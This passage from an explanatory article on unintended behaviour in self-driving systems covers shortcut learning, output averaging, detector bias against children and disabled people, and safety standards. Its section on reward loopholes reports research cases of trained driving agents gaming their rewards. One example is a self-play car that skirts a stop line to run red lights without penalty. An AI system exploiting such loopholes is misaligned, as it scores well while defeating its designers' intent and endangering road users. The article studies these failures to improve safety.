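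When the researchers then forced the car out of its lane, its planned path led towards the nearest point. In the training data the correct path always went through the points, so heading for one was a good prediction. Doing so also brought a straying car back to the centre of the lane every 30 metres or so, though nobody had designed it to recover this way. But when the next point was far away round a bend, the path towards it cut the corner and took the car into the opposing lane.

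TransFuser also drew a map of the road ahead as a side task, and in one of these failures the map was quite accurate but the planned path did not follow the road. Jaeger and colleagues suspected a step in the network that averages features over the whole scene, which discards their positions. When they replaced it with a step that keeps the positions, route completion rose to 93% and collisions with stationary objects fell by about half. The shortcut therefore depended on the structure of the network as well as on the data.

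PlanT 2.0 also has shortcuts. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of camera images, so Gerstenecker and colleagues could alter a scene precisely. When they moved a construction site out of the car's lane, either into the opposite lane or off to the right, the car still planned to swerve as if the site were in front of it. When they put the site back and removed only the cones behind the warning sign, the car planned to drive on as if the lane were clear. Construction sites in the simulator hardly varied, so swerving whenever there were cones had always been correct in training.

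In a second test, the researchers manually rotated the car while oncoming traffic blocked the way round an obstacle. When they had turned it about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed in all four scenes tested. The program that the model imitated pulled out only when the road was clear, so in training a car already pointing outwards always had a clear road. On a real road, oncoming traffic can appear just after a car has begun to pull out.

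PlanT 2.0, the model that failed in these ways, set a new record for learned planners on Bench2Drive, a standard set of CARLA tests. But it is a small model in a simulator, with perfect information about the objects around it. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for camera-based models in CARLA, but are less sure about driving elsewhere. Commercial fleets record many kinds of construction sites, so a robotaxi is less likely to learn this particular shortcut. But a model can learn a shortcut when two things coincide in its data, and that can happen in a large dataset too.

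A model trained on recordings of real driving may well learn to rely on the car's own motion. A car that is braking now will probably still be braking in half a second, whatever the reason, so the model can predict a good deal from the car's speed without using the cameras. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes this reliance to the usual structure of these models, which feeds the car's motion directly to the planning part.

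In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested how well a planner could drive without seeing the traffic. They replaced its camera images with stored data from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same place, which gave it information about the road layout but none about the vehicles currently there. It scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, a test built from real recordings. The same planner scored 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored data. In most cases where the planner without cameras stopped correctly at a red light, the car was already braking when the test began. The version with cameras could therefore ignore traffic and lose few points, though the result doesn't show that it does. The planner without cameras did much worse on Bench2Drive, where the drives are longer and the car's starting speed provides little information.

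Some newer models also describe the scene in words and give reasons for what they do. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still treats shortcuts as an open problem in end-to-end driving, and suggests that the words help less than they seem to. It cites a test in which the models' accuracy on questions about causes did not correlate with their accuracy in predicting a path. A correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that the car drove as it did for that reason.

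### Averaging between possible futures

A good driver could often reasonably do either of two things, but a model that must give a single answer may produce one in between. Suppose half the drivers in the recordings go through a junction at 29 kilometres per hour and the other half stop. Always predicting 29 gives an error of 29 half the time and no error the other half, while always predicting 14.5 gives an error of 14.5 every time. The average error is the same, but many training procedures square the errors, and the average squared error is half as large for the compromise. A model trained this way can therefore send the car into the junction at 14.5 kilometres per hour, a speed that none of the recorded drivers chose.

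Jaeger and colleagues found such a tendency in TransFuser, a driving system that learned by imitating another program. That program used four target speeds of 29, 18, 7 and 0 kilometres per hour, but TransFuser drove at speeds across the whole range from 0 to 29. For example, it slowed down as it approached a green light because the light might turn red. In another scene, it had already slowed down when a cyclist cut in front of it, so it stopped in time.

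To find out whether the averaging helped, the researchers built a version that assigned a probability to each of the four speeds. If it gave 29 a probability of 60% and 0 a probability of 40%, for example, it could drive at either the more likely speed, 29, or the weighted average, 17.4. Choosing the most likely speed led to 1.25 collisions with other vehicles per kilometre, and using the weighted average led to 0.83. The original TransFuser, which averaged without being designed to, had 0.70. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept this originally unintended bias by building the weighted average into their final model.

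Averaging is safer here than it would be in steering, because the midpoint between driving and stopping is driving slowly. If half the drivers pass a bollard on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it. This problem did not come up in the experiment, because the program being imitated always took the same path through a given scene.

### Reward loopholes

Reinforcement learning avoids some of the problems of imitation because the system no longer has to copy human drivers. But engineers must express good driving as a formula, and a trained system may find a reward loophole, which is a way to score well without doing what the formula was meant to measure.

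Engineers can sometimes spot a gap in a scoring formula by reading it. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the standard score for a Waymo dataset of difficult driving scenes, which compares a planned path with paths that human raters have marked. The score depends only on where the car would be after three seconds and after five, so a path could swing out of its lane at four seconds without losing points. For training, the researchers therefore added checks at one, two and four seconds.

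A reward can also score a plan without accounting for what happens when the car carries it out. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) adapts published driving models to real vehicles. One planner succeeded in 82.2% of tests in which each action affected what came next. After reinforcement learning with a reward that scored only the planned path, its success rate fell to 62.6%. With a reward that also accounted for the car's motion as it followed the plan, the planner succeeded in 84.8% of tests, although the car stalled in 14.1%. It reached 95.2% with the second reward only after first learning by imitation from driving in the new setting.

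*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) is the most detailed study of loopholes in driving. It comes from the University of Tartu in Estonia, where researchers hope to put a self-driving car on the city's streets. The models learned by self-play, in which copies of one model control all the moving vehicles and learn by driving among each other, without any human driving data. They drove on a detailed simulated map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. The cars earned points for reaching the next stage of their route and for keeping to their lane, and lost points for collisions, harsh acceleration and crossing a stop line at a red light.

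The researchers then tested the models in CARLA, where the models ran many red lights. The researchers watched recordings of 110 violations by one model, and in about 84% of them the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The Tartu simulator penalised a car if any part of it touched the line while the light was red. CARLA penalises a car that has not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red, even if it is past the line. The two rules differ by a few metres of road, and these cars had not broken the one they were trained under.

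The other 16%, about 18 violations, came from a real loophole. In the Tartu simulator, a stop line covers only the lane that leads into the intersection. The car moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and entered on red without a penalty. The designers wanted cars to wait at red lights, but they had penalised only touching the line. They now suggest also penalising cars for driving through the intersection while the light is red.

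Stop signs are a more complicated case because the designers knew that training did not penalise any of the violations. Their map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so the designers treated the line at either sign as a yield line and wanted the car to stop only if it had to let someone pass. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA and sorted them into three groups.

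| Share of the 117 violations | What the car did | How it compares with the designers' aim |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | Drove through when no other vehicle was there or none was in its way | As they wanted, though CARLA counts it as a violation |
| 24% | Stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | It yielded, and they had set no reward for stopping in the right place |
| 14% | Did not stop and created a dangerous situation | Against their aim |

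The dangerous cases come closest to an unintended bias. The designers wanted the car to yield, but they had not found a general way to compute whether it had, so they could not reward yielding. They relied on the penalty for collisions, which was often, but not always, enough. In a separate test, they staged 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts between a car on the main road and a car behind a stop line. When they hid the line from the software, only one outcome changed. The line had never affected the score, and the model had apparently not learned to use it.

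Some considerate driving also appeared without a specific reward for it. The car stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk and gave way to 85% of those already crossing, mostly by passing behind them.

### What a similar reward produced elsewhere

The Tartu researchers were following Gigaflow, a simulator and training method from Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used it to train a model on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, also with no human data (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow represented traffic lights and penalised red-light violations much as they did. Yet the model trained with Gigaflow ran very few red lights. The table gives red-light violation rates on three sets of CARLA routes, including those for a second Tartu model that uses a different network design, Deep Sets.

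| Routes | Gigaflow | Tartu, Transformer | Tartu, Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 0.01 | 2.20 | 1.18 |
| LAV | 0.00 | 3.66 | 1.12 |
| Longest6 | 0.04 | 2.82 | 0.18 |

The objective alone does not determine behaviour, since two systems with nearly the same written objective behave so differently. A loophole in the reward explains why a car could get round the line without a penalty, but not why the Tartu car did so and Gigaflow's apparently did not. Several other differences between the systems could explain this. Gigaflow's model has about ten times as many adjustable numbers as the Tartu models. It trained for the equivalent of 9,500 years of driving, against 57 for the Tartu Transformer, and it practised on altered versions of CARLA's own maps.

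Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Even the two Tartu models, which shared a reward and a map, differed in more than their design. Deep Sets went through 630 years of driving in the same training time, and it got only about half as far as the Transformer on the Longest6 routes. The two teams' rewards may also differ slightly. For example, Gigaflow's main text mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but its detailed list has one only for crossing the line at a red light.

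The length of the red lights in the training world can affect whether a car learns to stop at them. Reinforcement learning normally gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose that reaching the destination earns 1 point and that each second of delay takes 1% off the remaining value. Waiting 10 seconds at a red light then lowers the reward by about 0.1 points, and waiting a minute lowers it by about 0.45. If the penalty for running the light is 0.3, the car scores best by stopping at short lights and running long ones.

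Cusumano-Towner and colleagues foresaw this and kept every red light in training to 10 seconds or less, so that a car with a high penalty for running one never gained by doing so. In tests, the car also waited at much longer lights. The Tartu team used the same limit. If either team had used realistic light timings with the same reward, its cars might have learned to run red lights. An engineer who copied the reward from the paper but not the timing of the lights could therefore get a car that drives differently.

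The reward still limits which behaviours a system is likely to learn. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Gigaflow's designers added reward terms that ruled out much of this, and its cars ended up taking turns to merge from two lanes, as people do, without ever having seen a person drive. This is another reason not to assume that the human-looking manoeuvres in Zoox's recall came from recordings of human driving.

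### Sound parts that interact badly

PlanT 2.0 provides a case similar to Waymo's school bus recall, but in a system that outsiders can examine.

Gerstenecker and colleagues did not give the model the car's current speed. When they had tried including it, performance had dropped, probably because the model used the speed as a shortcut. Leaving it out was reasonable, but it meant the model could not tell whether the car was moving or standing still.

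In one CARLA scene, a parked car pulls out in front of an approaching car driven by the model. The simulator uses the approaching car's speed to decide when the parked car pulls out. The model had seen the scene often enough in training to recognise the arrangement of parked cars, so it braked before anything had moved. Because this slowed its car, the parked car pulled out later than it ever had in training, when the model's car was less than 6 metres away. In training, the other car had always merged before the gap was that small. The model planned to drive on at 36 kilometres per hour, though its car might already have been standing still, and the two cars collided. Braking early for a parked car is normally cautious, and the simulator's timing worked as its makers intended. The crash happened only because both were combined with a model that had no information about its own speed.

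A human driver can be one of the interacting parts in a supervised system. In *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (Melman, Beckers and Abbink, 2020), drivers received help staying in their lane through gentle forces on the steering wheel. At a fixed speed, the help made driving safer and more comfortable. But drivers who could choose their speed began to speed, which cancelled the benefit. When the researchers reduced the help above the speed limit, drivers settled at around the limit. Tests of the steering system or the driver alone would not have revealed the speeding, because it came from how drivers responded to the help.

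### Fleets of identical cars

Cars that run the same software can also affect one another. In self-play, designers deliberately train a model among copies of itself, which can produce habits that work better with those copies than with anyone else. In the 63 staged encounters in Tartu, no two cars collided, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way to the one from the side road. This worked because both cars ran the same model, whereas a human driver on the main road would expect to go first. In CARLA, where other software controls the traffic, the Tartu car sometimes met an oncoming vehicle while overtaking. Both braked and neither made room, so they remained stuck. Sisask and colleagues think their models relied too heavily on other vehicles cooperating.

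Cornelisse and colleagues trained a driving model by self-play, giving it 1 point for reaching the destination and minus 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The model collided in 1.0% of scenes when it drove among copies of itself. When it drove among recorded human drivers, it collided in 2.7% of scenes and was at fault in 2.1%. The recorded drivers could not react to it, so some of these collisions were unavoidable.

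The researchers then kept the reward but also trained the car towards the choices of a model that had imitated just 30 minutes of human driving. This made the car fit in much better with people, and at-fault collisions fell to 0.7%. However, the car left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%.

In a well-known real-world case, Waymo's robotaxis started honking at each other on 28 July 2024 in a San Francisco car park that Waymo had rented for cars to wait in between rides. The Los Angeles Times article *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) quotes a neighbour, Randol White, who had expected the cars to be quieter than the baseball fans who used to park there. White found the honking funny at first, but it often woke him in the middle of the night.

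Waymo explained in ABC7 News' *Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF* (2024) that the cars had software to prevent slow-moving crashes. A Waymo car sounded its horn if another vehicle reversed towards it. This makes sense with human drivers, who may not have looked before reversing. But in the car park, the reversing vehicles were other Waymo cars with nobody in them to warn. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes the result as chain reactions.

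Each car was following the horn rule Waymo had chosen, but nobody had intended the rule to fill a car park with honking at night. A test of one car among human drivers would not have revealed the problem. Human drivers differ in how readily they honk, so a crowded car park rarely prompts all of them to do it. Every car in a fleet has the same threshold, so a situation that makes one car honk will make any other car in the same position honk too.

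The honking continued after at least two software updates, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. The Verge's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* reports that a patch seemed to stop the cars from honking inside the car park. But on the first night after the patch, several cars missed the car park, and the neighbours still heard horns.

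## Do self-driving cars detect some people less reliably than others?

Cars in the same fleet share a pedestrian detector, the part of the perception software that finds people in the sensor data. If it often overlooks children, every car has the same weakness. Researchers have found that openly available detectors miss children much more often than adults. Their findings on skin tone conflict, and they have hardly tested detection of disabled people. These findings come from research models, not from the software in commercial cars.

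### How a detector is trained and scored

People prepare the training data by drawing a box round each pedestrian in thousands of street images. Training then adjusts a neural network until its boxes come close to the human-drawn ones. On a new image, the network proposes boxes and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold.

Researchers test the detector by comparing its boxes with hand-drawn ones on other images. They calculate the overlap between two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Suppose the hand-drawn box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 30 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 14,000 pixels and together cover 26,000, so the overlap is 54%. Researchers usually count a person as detected if the overlap is at least 50%. The miss rate is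 the share of people the detector fails to find.

The miss rate also depends on the confidence threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) found that the detector F2DNet missed 3.6% of pedestrians when they kept all its boxes and 39.5% when they kept only those scoring at least 0.75. With a lower threshold, a detector finds more people but also raises more false alarms, and a car that brakes when nobody is there may be hit from behind. Engineers who set the threshold choose a balance between these errors, but they may never check which people the detector misses as a result.

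### Why some groups are missed more often

Training usually gives every labelled person the same weight, so a group that rarely appears has little influence on the network. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, labelled skin tone in the training images of BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and found about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people. Children also appear rarely, and Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, suggests that one reason is that school keeps them off the streets during working hours.

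Some people would be harder to detect even with a balanced dataset. A child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance and is more likely to be running or bending down. Darkness reduces the contrast between a person and the background, and a parked car may hide everything below the waist.

Labelling can also make detection uneven. If annotators overlook someone, that person counts as background in training, and the network learns to ignore similar people. Labelling conventions also differ between datasets. According to Wilson and colleagues, person boxes in BDD100K often include umbrellas and suitcases, while those in MS COCO, a set of everyday photographs widely used for training, generally do not. A detector trained on one dataset and tested on the other may therefore draw a box of the wrong size round someone with a suitcase. If that box overlaps the labelled one too little,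 the test records a miss even though the detector found the person.

### Children, and women at night

Brandão compared 33 detection methods, only two of which used deep neural networks. The 24 most accurate all missed children more often than adults, by a factor of 1.4 on average. But the test images contained only 589 people, about 40 of them children, and did not show driving scenes.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test of eight deep-learning detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. They labelled 20,115 people by age and 16,070 by gender, and used existing skin-tone labels for 3,513 people in BDD100K. The table gives the miss rates, averaged over the eight detectors.

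| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. At night the gap grew from 22 to 25 percentage points, but the ratio of the miss rate for children to that for adults fell from 2.2 to 1.7 because the detectors missed many more adults too. Darkness therefore made the bias worse in absolute terms but not in relative terms. The night figures are less certain, since the dataset taken entirely at night contains only 68 children.

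By day, the eight detectors missed male and female pedestrians about equally often. At night, all eight missed female pedestrians more often, and the difference was statistically significant for six. Li and colleagues do not establish why, but the groups might differ in clothing or distance from the car, for example.

They suggest that the detectors miss children more often because of body size, since the people missed tended to have small bounding boxes, as children do. They also repeated the test with as few as 20% of the adults, and the gap remained. The gap therefore does not depend on the proportion of children in the test images, but a shortage of children in the training images could still be a cause. Researchers could separate the two causes by retraining the detectors with more images of children, or by comparing children and adults whose boxes are the same height.

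A more accurate detector can have a wider gap in accuracy between groups and still be safer for all of them. Faster R-CNN missed 5% of adults and 26% of children, about five times the rate. PRNet missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, a much smaller ratio, but a child would be safer with Faster R-CNN. In 2019, Brandão also found that the most accurate method had one of the widest gaps between children and adults, yet detected more children than the next best method. An engineer who compared only overall accuracy would pick the more accurate detector without learning about the gap. If the engineer had seen the separate figures for adults and children and accepted them, the gap would be a tolerated side effect.

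### Skin tone

The early evidence of a skin-tone bias comes from Wilson and colleagues, who tested eight versions of two common detectors on 487 people in BDD100K. They scored the detectors by average precision, which rises when a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms. When they required a 75% overlap between the detector's box and the labelled one, the average score was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. At 50%, the scores were almost equal, at 92.0 and 91.4. In the earlier example, a box 30 pixels out of place would pass the looser test and fail the stricter one. The detectors therefore seem to have found both groups about equally well but drawn less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people, which could still matter if a car misjudges where someone is standing.

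Only 100 of the 487 people had darker skin, and the researchers calculated that the score for this group could be off by as much as 17 points. They would have needed about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people to confirm a gap of 5 points. All eight versions scored higher on lighter-skinned people under the strict test, but they were all tested on the same 487 people, so their agreement adds less certainty than it seems to.

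In the final version of the study by Li and colleagues, the detectors missed slightly more light-skinned than dark-skinned people, both overall and at night, but neither difference was significant. News coverage in 2023 reported a larger gap, in the opposite direction, based on an early version of the study. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Driverless car, less attentive to minority groups* reported that detection was 7.52% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians than for dark-skinned ones. King's College London's press release *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* added that the bias increased significantly in low light.

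The overall difference of 0.44 points is an average across detectors that behaved differently. All four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people more often, three of them significantly so, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians missed dark-skinned people more often, though not significantly. A company therefore cannot assume from the average that its own detector detects both groups equally well.

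Later work has not found a consistent disadvantage for darker skin either. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested a newer general-purpose detector, YOLO11, on photographs labelled by skin tone and found that it detected people with darker skin somewhat better. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested another detector design in photographs and in the CARLA simulator, and found that the effect of skin tone depended partly on how the groups were distributed in the scene.

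One reason for the conflict may be that photographs of different groups also differ in other ways. If one group appears more often in crowded streets, a detector that handles crowds badly will miss more of that group, whatever their skin tone. *ICON²* (Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for identifying and controlling for such factors. In a simulator, researchers can change only a pedestrian's skin tone while keeping the street, weather and distance the same, but a simulated person may not look enough like a real one.

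### Posture and hidden bodies

Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians filmed in 31 European cities, and used labelled joints such as knees and elbows to classify each pedestrian's pose automatically. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The table shows how much the miss rate differed with posture and with hidden joints.

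| Comparison | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs straight and together, against legs apart or bent | 6.8 points higher |
| Arms straight, against at least one elbow bent | 4.9 points higher |
| Side view, against back view | 6.3 points higher |
| Side view, against front view | 3.0 points higher |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden, against visible | 21.1 points higher |
| A wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden, against visible | 12.2 points higher |
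| An eye, ear or the nose hidden, against visible | 4.7 points higher |

Some of these differences affect people at risky moments, because someone with legs together is often standing at a crossing, and someone seen from the side is often walking across the road. The differences due to posture were about as large among pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, who are usually closer to the car, so small size in the image does not explain them.

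A shortage of examples may not explain all of these differences either. Pedestrians with straight arms were three times as common in these images as those with bent elbows, but the detectors missed the straight-armed pedestrians more often. Perhaps a bent arm makes a more recognisable outline, though the study did not test this. The study also used single images, so the legs were the only evidence of whether someone was walking.

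### Wheelchair users and other disabled people

*Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022) describes a test involving a woman who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. A researcher showed images of her to a driving model, which did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should continue through the intersection, where it would have hit her. Moura, who wrote the brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, calls this anecdotal evidence. The test shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often, because it involved only one person and one model.

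Moura objects to developers treating disabled people as "edge cases", and argues that detection fails because of design decisions, not because some people are harder to identify. The results for children suggest this is only partly true, since a smaller body fills fewer pixels in a camera image. But developers choose the camera's resolution, the people in the training images and the miss rate they accept when they release the software. Moura accepts that the resulting bias need not be intentional.

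The larger studies do not fill this gap. Li and colleagues left out disability because they could not identify it consistently in images from car cameras. Suitable test images have also been scarce. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of more than 17,000 images of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) added 942 labelled examples of people with disabilities.

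Researchers have since begun to build more detailed tests. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers, and tested seven detectors on the images. Their labels distinguish people pushing empty wheelchairs from people pushing occupied ones, and mark the pusher, the seated person and the whole group separately. These labels let researchers check whether a detector has found two people or merged them into one.

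For *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 images to test whether software can tell manual wheelchairs from powered ones. This ability would help accessible vehicles serve their passengers. Accuracy dropped when the images were very blurred. The images don't come from robotaxis in traffic, so they don't show how often a robotaxi misses a wheelchair user.

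A car may also treat people differently after detecting them. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on written traffic scenes. One chose to stop for only 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed.

### How an average can hide a group

A detector can meet a strict safety requirement overall and still fail one group. In an invented example from *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a train must detect people on the track and may miss a person with a probability of at most 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸, twice the limit.

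Wiesbrock assumes two groups of equal size, which puts the average almost exactly at the limit. If dark-skinned people instead make up 40% of those on the track, the average is:

0.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.4 × (2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁹

The system now passes, although it is just as dangerous to each dark-skinned person as before. It can detect a smaller group much less reliably and still pass. If wheelchair users were 1% of the people on the track and the system missed everyone else at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, it could miss wheelchair users at almost 100 times the limit and still pass.

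Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately. Testers then need enough examples of every group, which greatly increases the amount of testing because the limit is so low. They also have to decide in advance which groups to check, and few would have thought to check people with straight arms.

### From a missed detection to a collision

The research detectors missed between a few per cent and more than half of the people in single images. A moving car is likely to miss a smaller share of pedestrians, because it takes many images of the same person and many cars also have lidar and radar.

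Suppose a car takes five images of a pedestrian and has an independent chance of detecting them in each. With the average miss rates from Li and colleagues, it would miss about 1.6% of children and 0.08% of adults in all five. Both figures are far lower than for one image, but the ratio between them grows from less than 2 to more than 20. In practice the chances are not independent, because a child half hidden by a van in one image is probably half hidden in the next. Repeated images therefore help less than this calculation suggests, and their effect on the gap between children and adults is hard to predict.

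Sensors other than cameras may reduce some gaps more than others. Lidar supplies its own light, so it should depend less on street lighting than a camera does. But a small body reflects fewer laser pulses than a large one, and a van can hide a pedestrian from lidar as well as from cameras. Brandão warns that a lidar detector can also learn from unbalanced data. Pathiraja and colleagues point out that some automated vehicles rely on cameras alone, and the camera studies are more relevant to those.

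Late detection can be dangerous because a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 7 metres in half a second. A car may also detect a person without recognising them as a person. Before an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and its prediction of her path kept changing. A miss rate measured on single images would not capture this kind of failure.

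It is hard to tell from crash records whether some groups are in greater danger because, like the school bus figures, they omit the number of safe encounters. If a fleet hits more children than expected, the detector may miss children more often, or children may run into the road more often. Researchers would also need to know the distance and lighting of each group's encounters with the cars.

Poor detection of a small group is especially hard to spot from crash counts. If 1% of the pedestrians a fleet meets use wheelchairs, and each is five times as likely as anyone else to be hit, there is still a better than even chance that none of the first ten pedestrians hit will be a wheelchair user. A record with no such crashes would therefore be weak evidence that the cars detect wheelchair users well.

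A single crash can reveal more if the company releases the car's recordings, because they can show when each sensor first picked up the person and how the software classified them. The company could also compare groups without waiting for crashes, by measuring how far away its cars were when they first recognised each pedestrian. Outsiders cannot make this comparison. Georgia Tech, where Wilson and colleagues did their work, noted that the researchers could not examine the models or training data that the industry uses.

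## Why is unintended behaviour so hard to find before release?

Waymo can examine its software, sensors and drive recordings, which outside researchers cannot. Yet it learned that its cars were passing school buses only after it had installed the faulty release on most of its fleet. Such behaviour is hard to find partly because engineers can only check for behaviour they have thought of, and partly because a fault that appears once in several million miles can easily stay hidden in any test a company can finish before release.

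### Nobody has written down what correct driving is

A test compares what a car did with what it should have done, but there is no complete statement of what a car should do on open roads. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify the "semantic gap". A manufacturer may intend its car to drive safely and considerately through a city, but the specification consists of explicit requirements that engineers can build and test, and these don't cover everything the manufacturer intends. The semantic gap concerns whether designers can say what they want, unlike Héder's design-time knowledge gap, which concerns what they can predict.

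Burton and colleagues attribute the gap to crowded, changing streets, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to software. For example, a car that never crosses a solid line to get round an obstacle may be hit from behind. But if designers allow it to cross, they have to specify when, and human drivers decide this by judgement, without a list of conditions.

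A machine learning model can learn from examples what nobody can put into rules, but Burton and colleagues argue that engineers must still show that the learned behaviour matches an intention they never fully specified. In their illustration, a network gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. A tester can easily mark the second answer wrong, but it is harder to decide whether the car should brake after the first frame or wait for a third, and the requirements may not cover that.

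*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons why engineers will always leave some events out. People will invent new objects after the software is finished, and companies will send cars to places that the developers never studied. Events that the developers considered separately may also happen together. A scene with 20 features, each of which can take five values, has about 95 trillion possible combinations.

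Marron and colleagues open with a picture of motorists in Japan in 2011 making U-turns as a tsunami approaches. Most of those drivers had probably never practised this, and Marron and colleagues think engineers can prepare software for similar surprises with general rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". This is sensible, but it works only if the system detects that something is wrong. Avride's cars made unsafe sideways movements while their software rated those movements as reliable, so this rule would not have stopped them.

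Companies can narrow the semantic gap by restricting where the car drives, limiting machine learning to well-defined tasks, or having the car pull over when a scene is ambiguous. Burton and colleagues point out that most of these measures make the car less useful. They also expect engineers to keep amending the specification after release, as they learn how the system behaves on real roads.

### Hazards in a system where nothing is broken

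ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. When Waymo's cars drove past school buses, no component had failed. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard, covers hazards like this, which arise when the specification leaves something out or when a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the scene. It also covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee.

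Engineers who follow ISO 21448 divide all possible driving scenarios into four groups. The examples here are invented, except the last, which is based on Waymo's recall.

| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers know of the scenario** | It stops for a school bus in clear weather | It misses the bus's flashing lights when the sun is low |
| **Engineers do not know of it** | It stops for a bus painted in an unusual colour | It drives off because it calculates that it is blocking the bus |

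Engineers try to shrink both groups of unsafe scenarios, the known and the unknown. If they know that low sun is a problem, they can add a sensor, improve the software or keep the car off the road at that hour. If they leave it alone, it becomes a tolerated side effect. For unknown hazards, they have to keep searching until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small. Nobody can count the unknown scenarios that remain, so engineers have to base that argument partly on how often cars have problems.

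The search usually starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers take each thing the car does and ask what would happen if it did so too early, too late, for too short a time or not at all. For example, a car that waits too short a time for a school bus could move off while children are still crossing, which is the hazard in Waymo's recall. The method is good at finding harmful outcomes because there are relatively few of them.

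Hazard analysis is poor at finding what would trigger unintended behaviour. To foresee the school bus fault, analysts would have had to consider the rule about priority vehicles together with a new method of prediction. A system with 200 features has 19,900 pairs to consider and more than 1.3 million groups of three, and each release may change how the features interact. Hazard analysis also doesn't show how often a trigger occurs, and it may leave out behaviour that isn't dangerous. A safety team could have examined Waymo's horn rule carefully without considering how the horns would sound in a full car park at night.

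### How many miles a clean record needs

Suppose a fault has a small probability p of appearing in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving n miles without seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate per mile is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record over those miles would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the clean record doesn't establish that.

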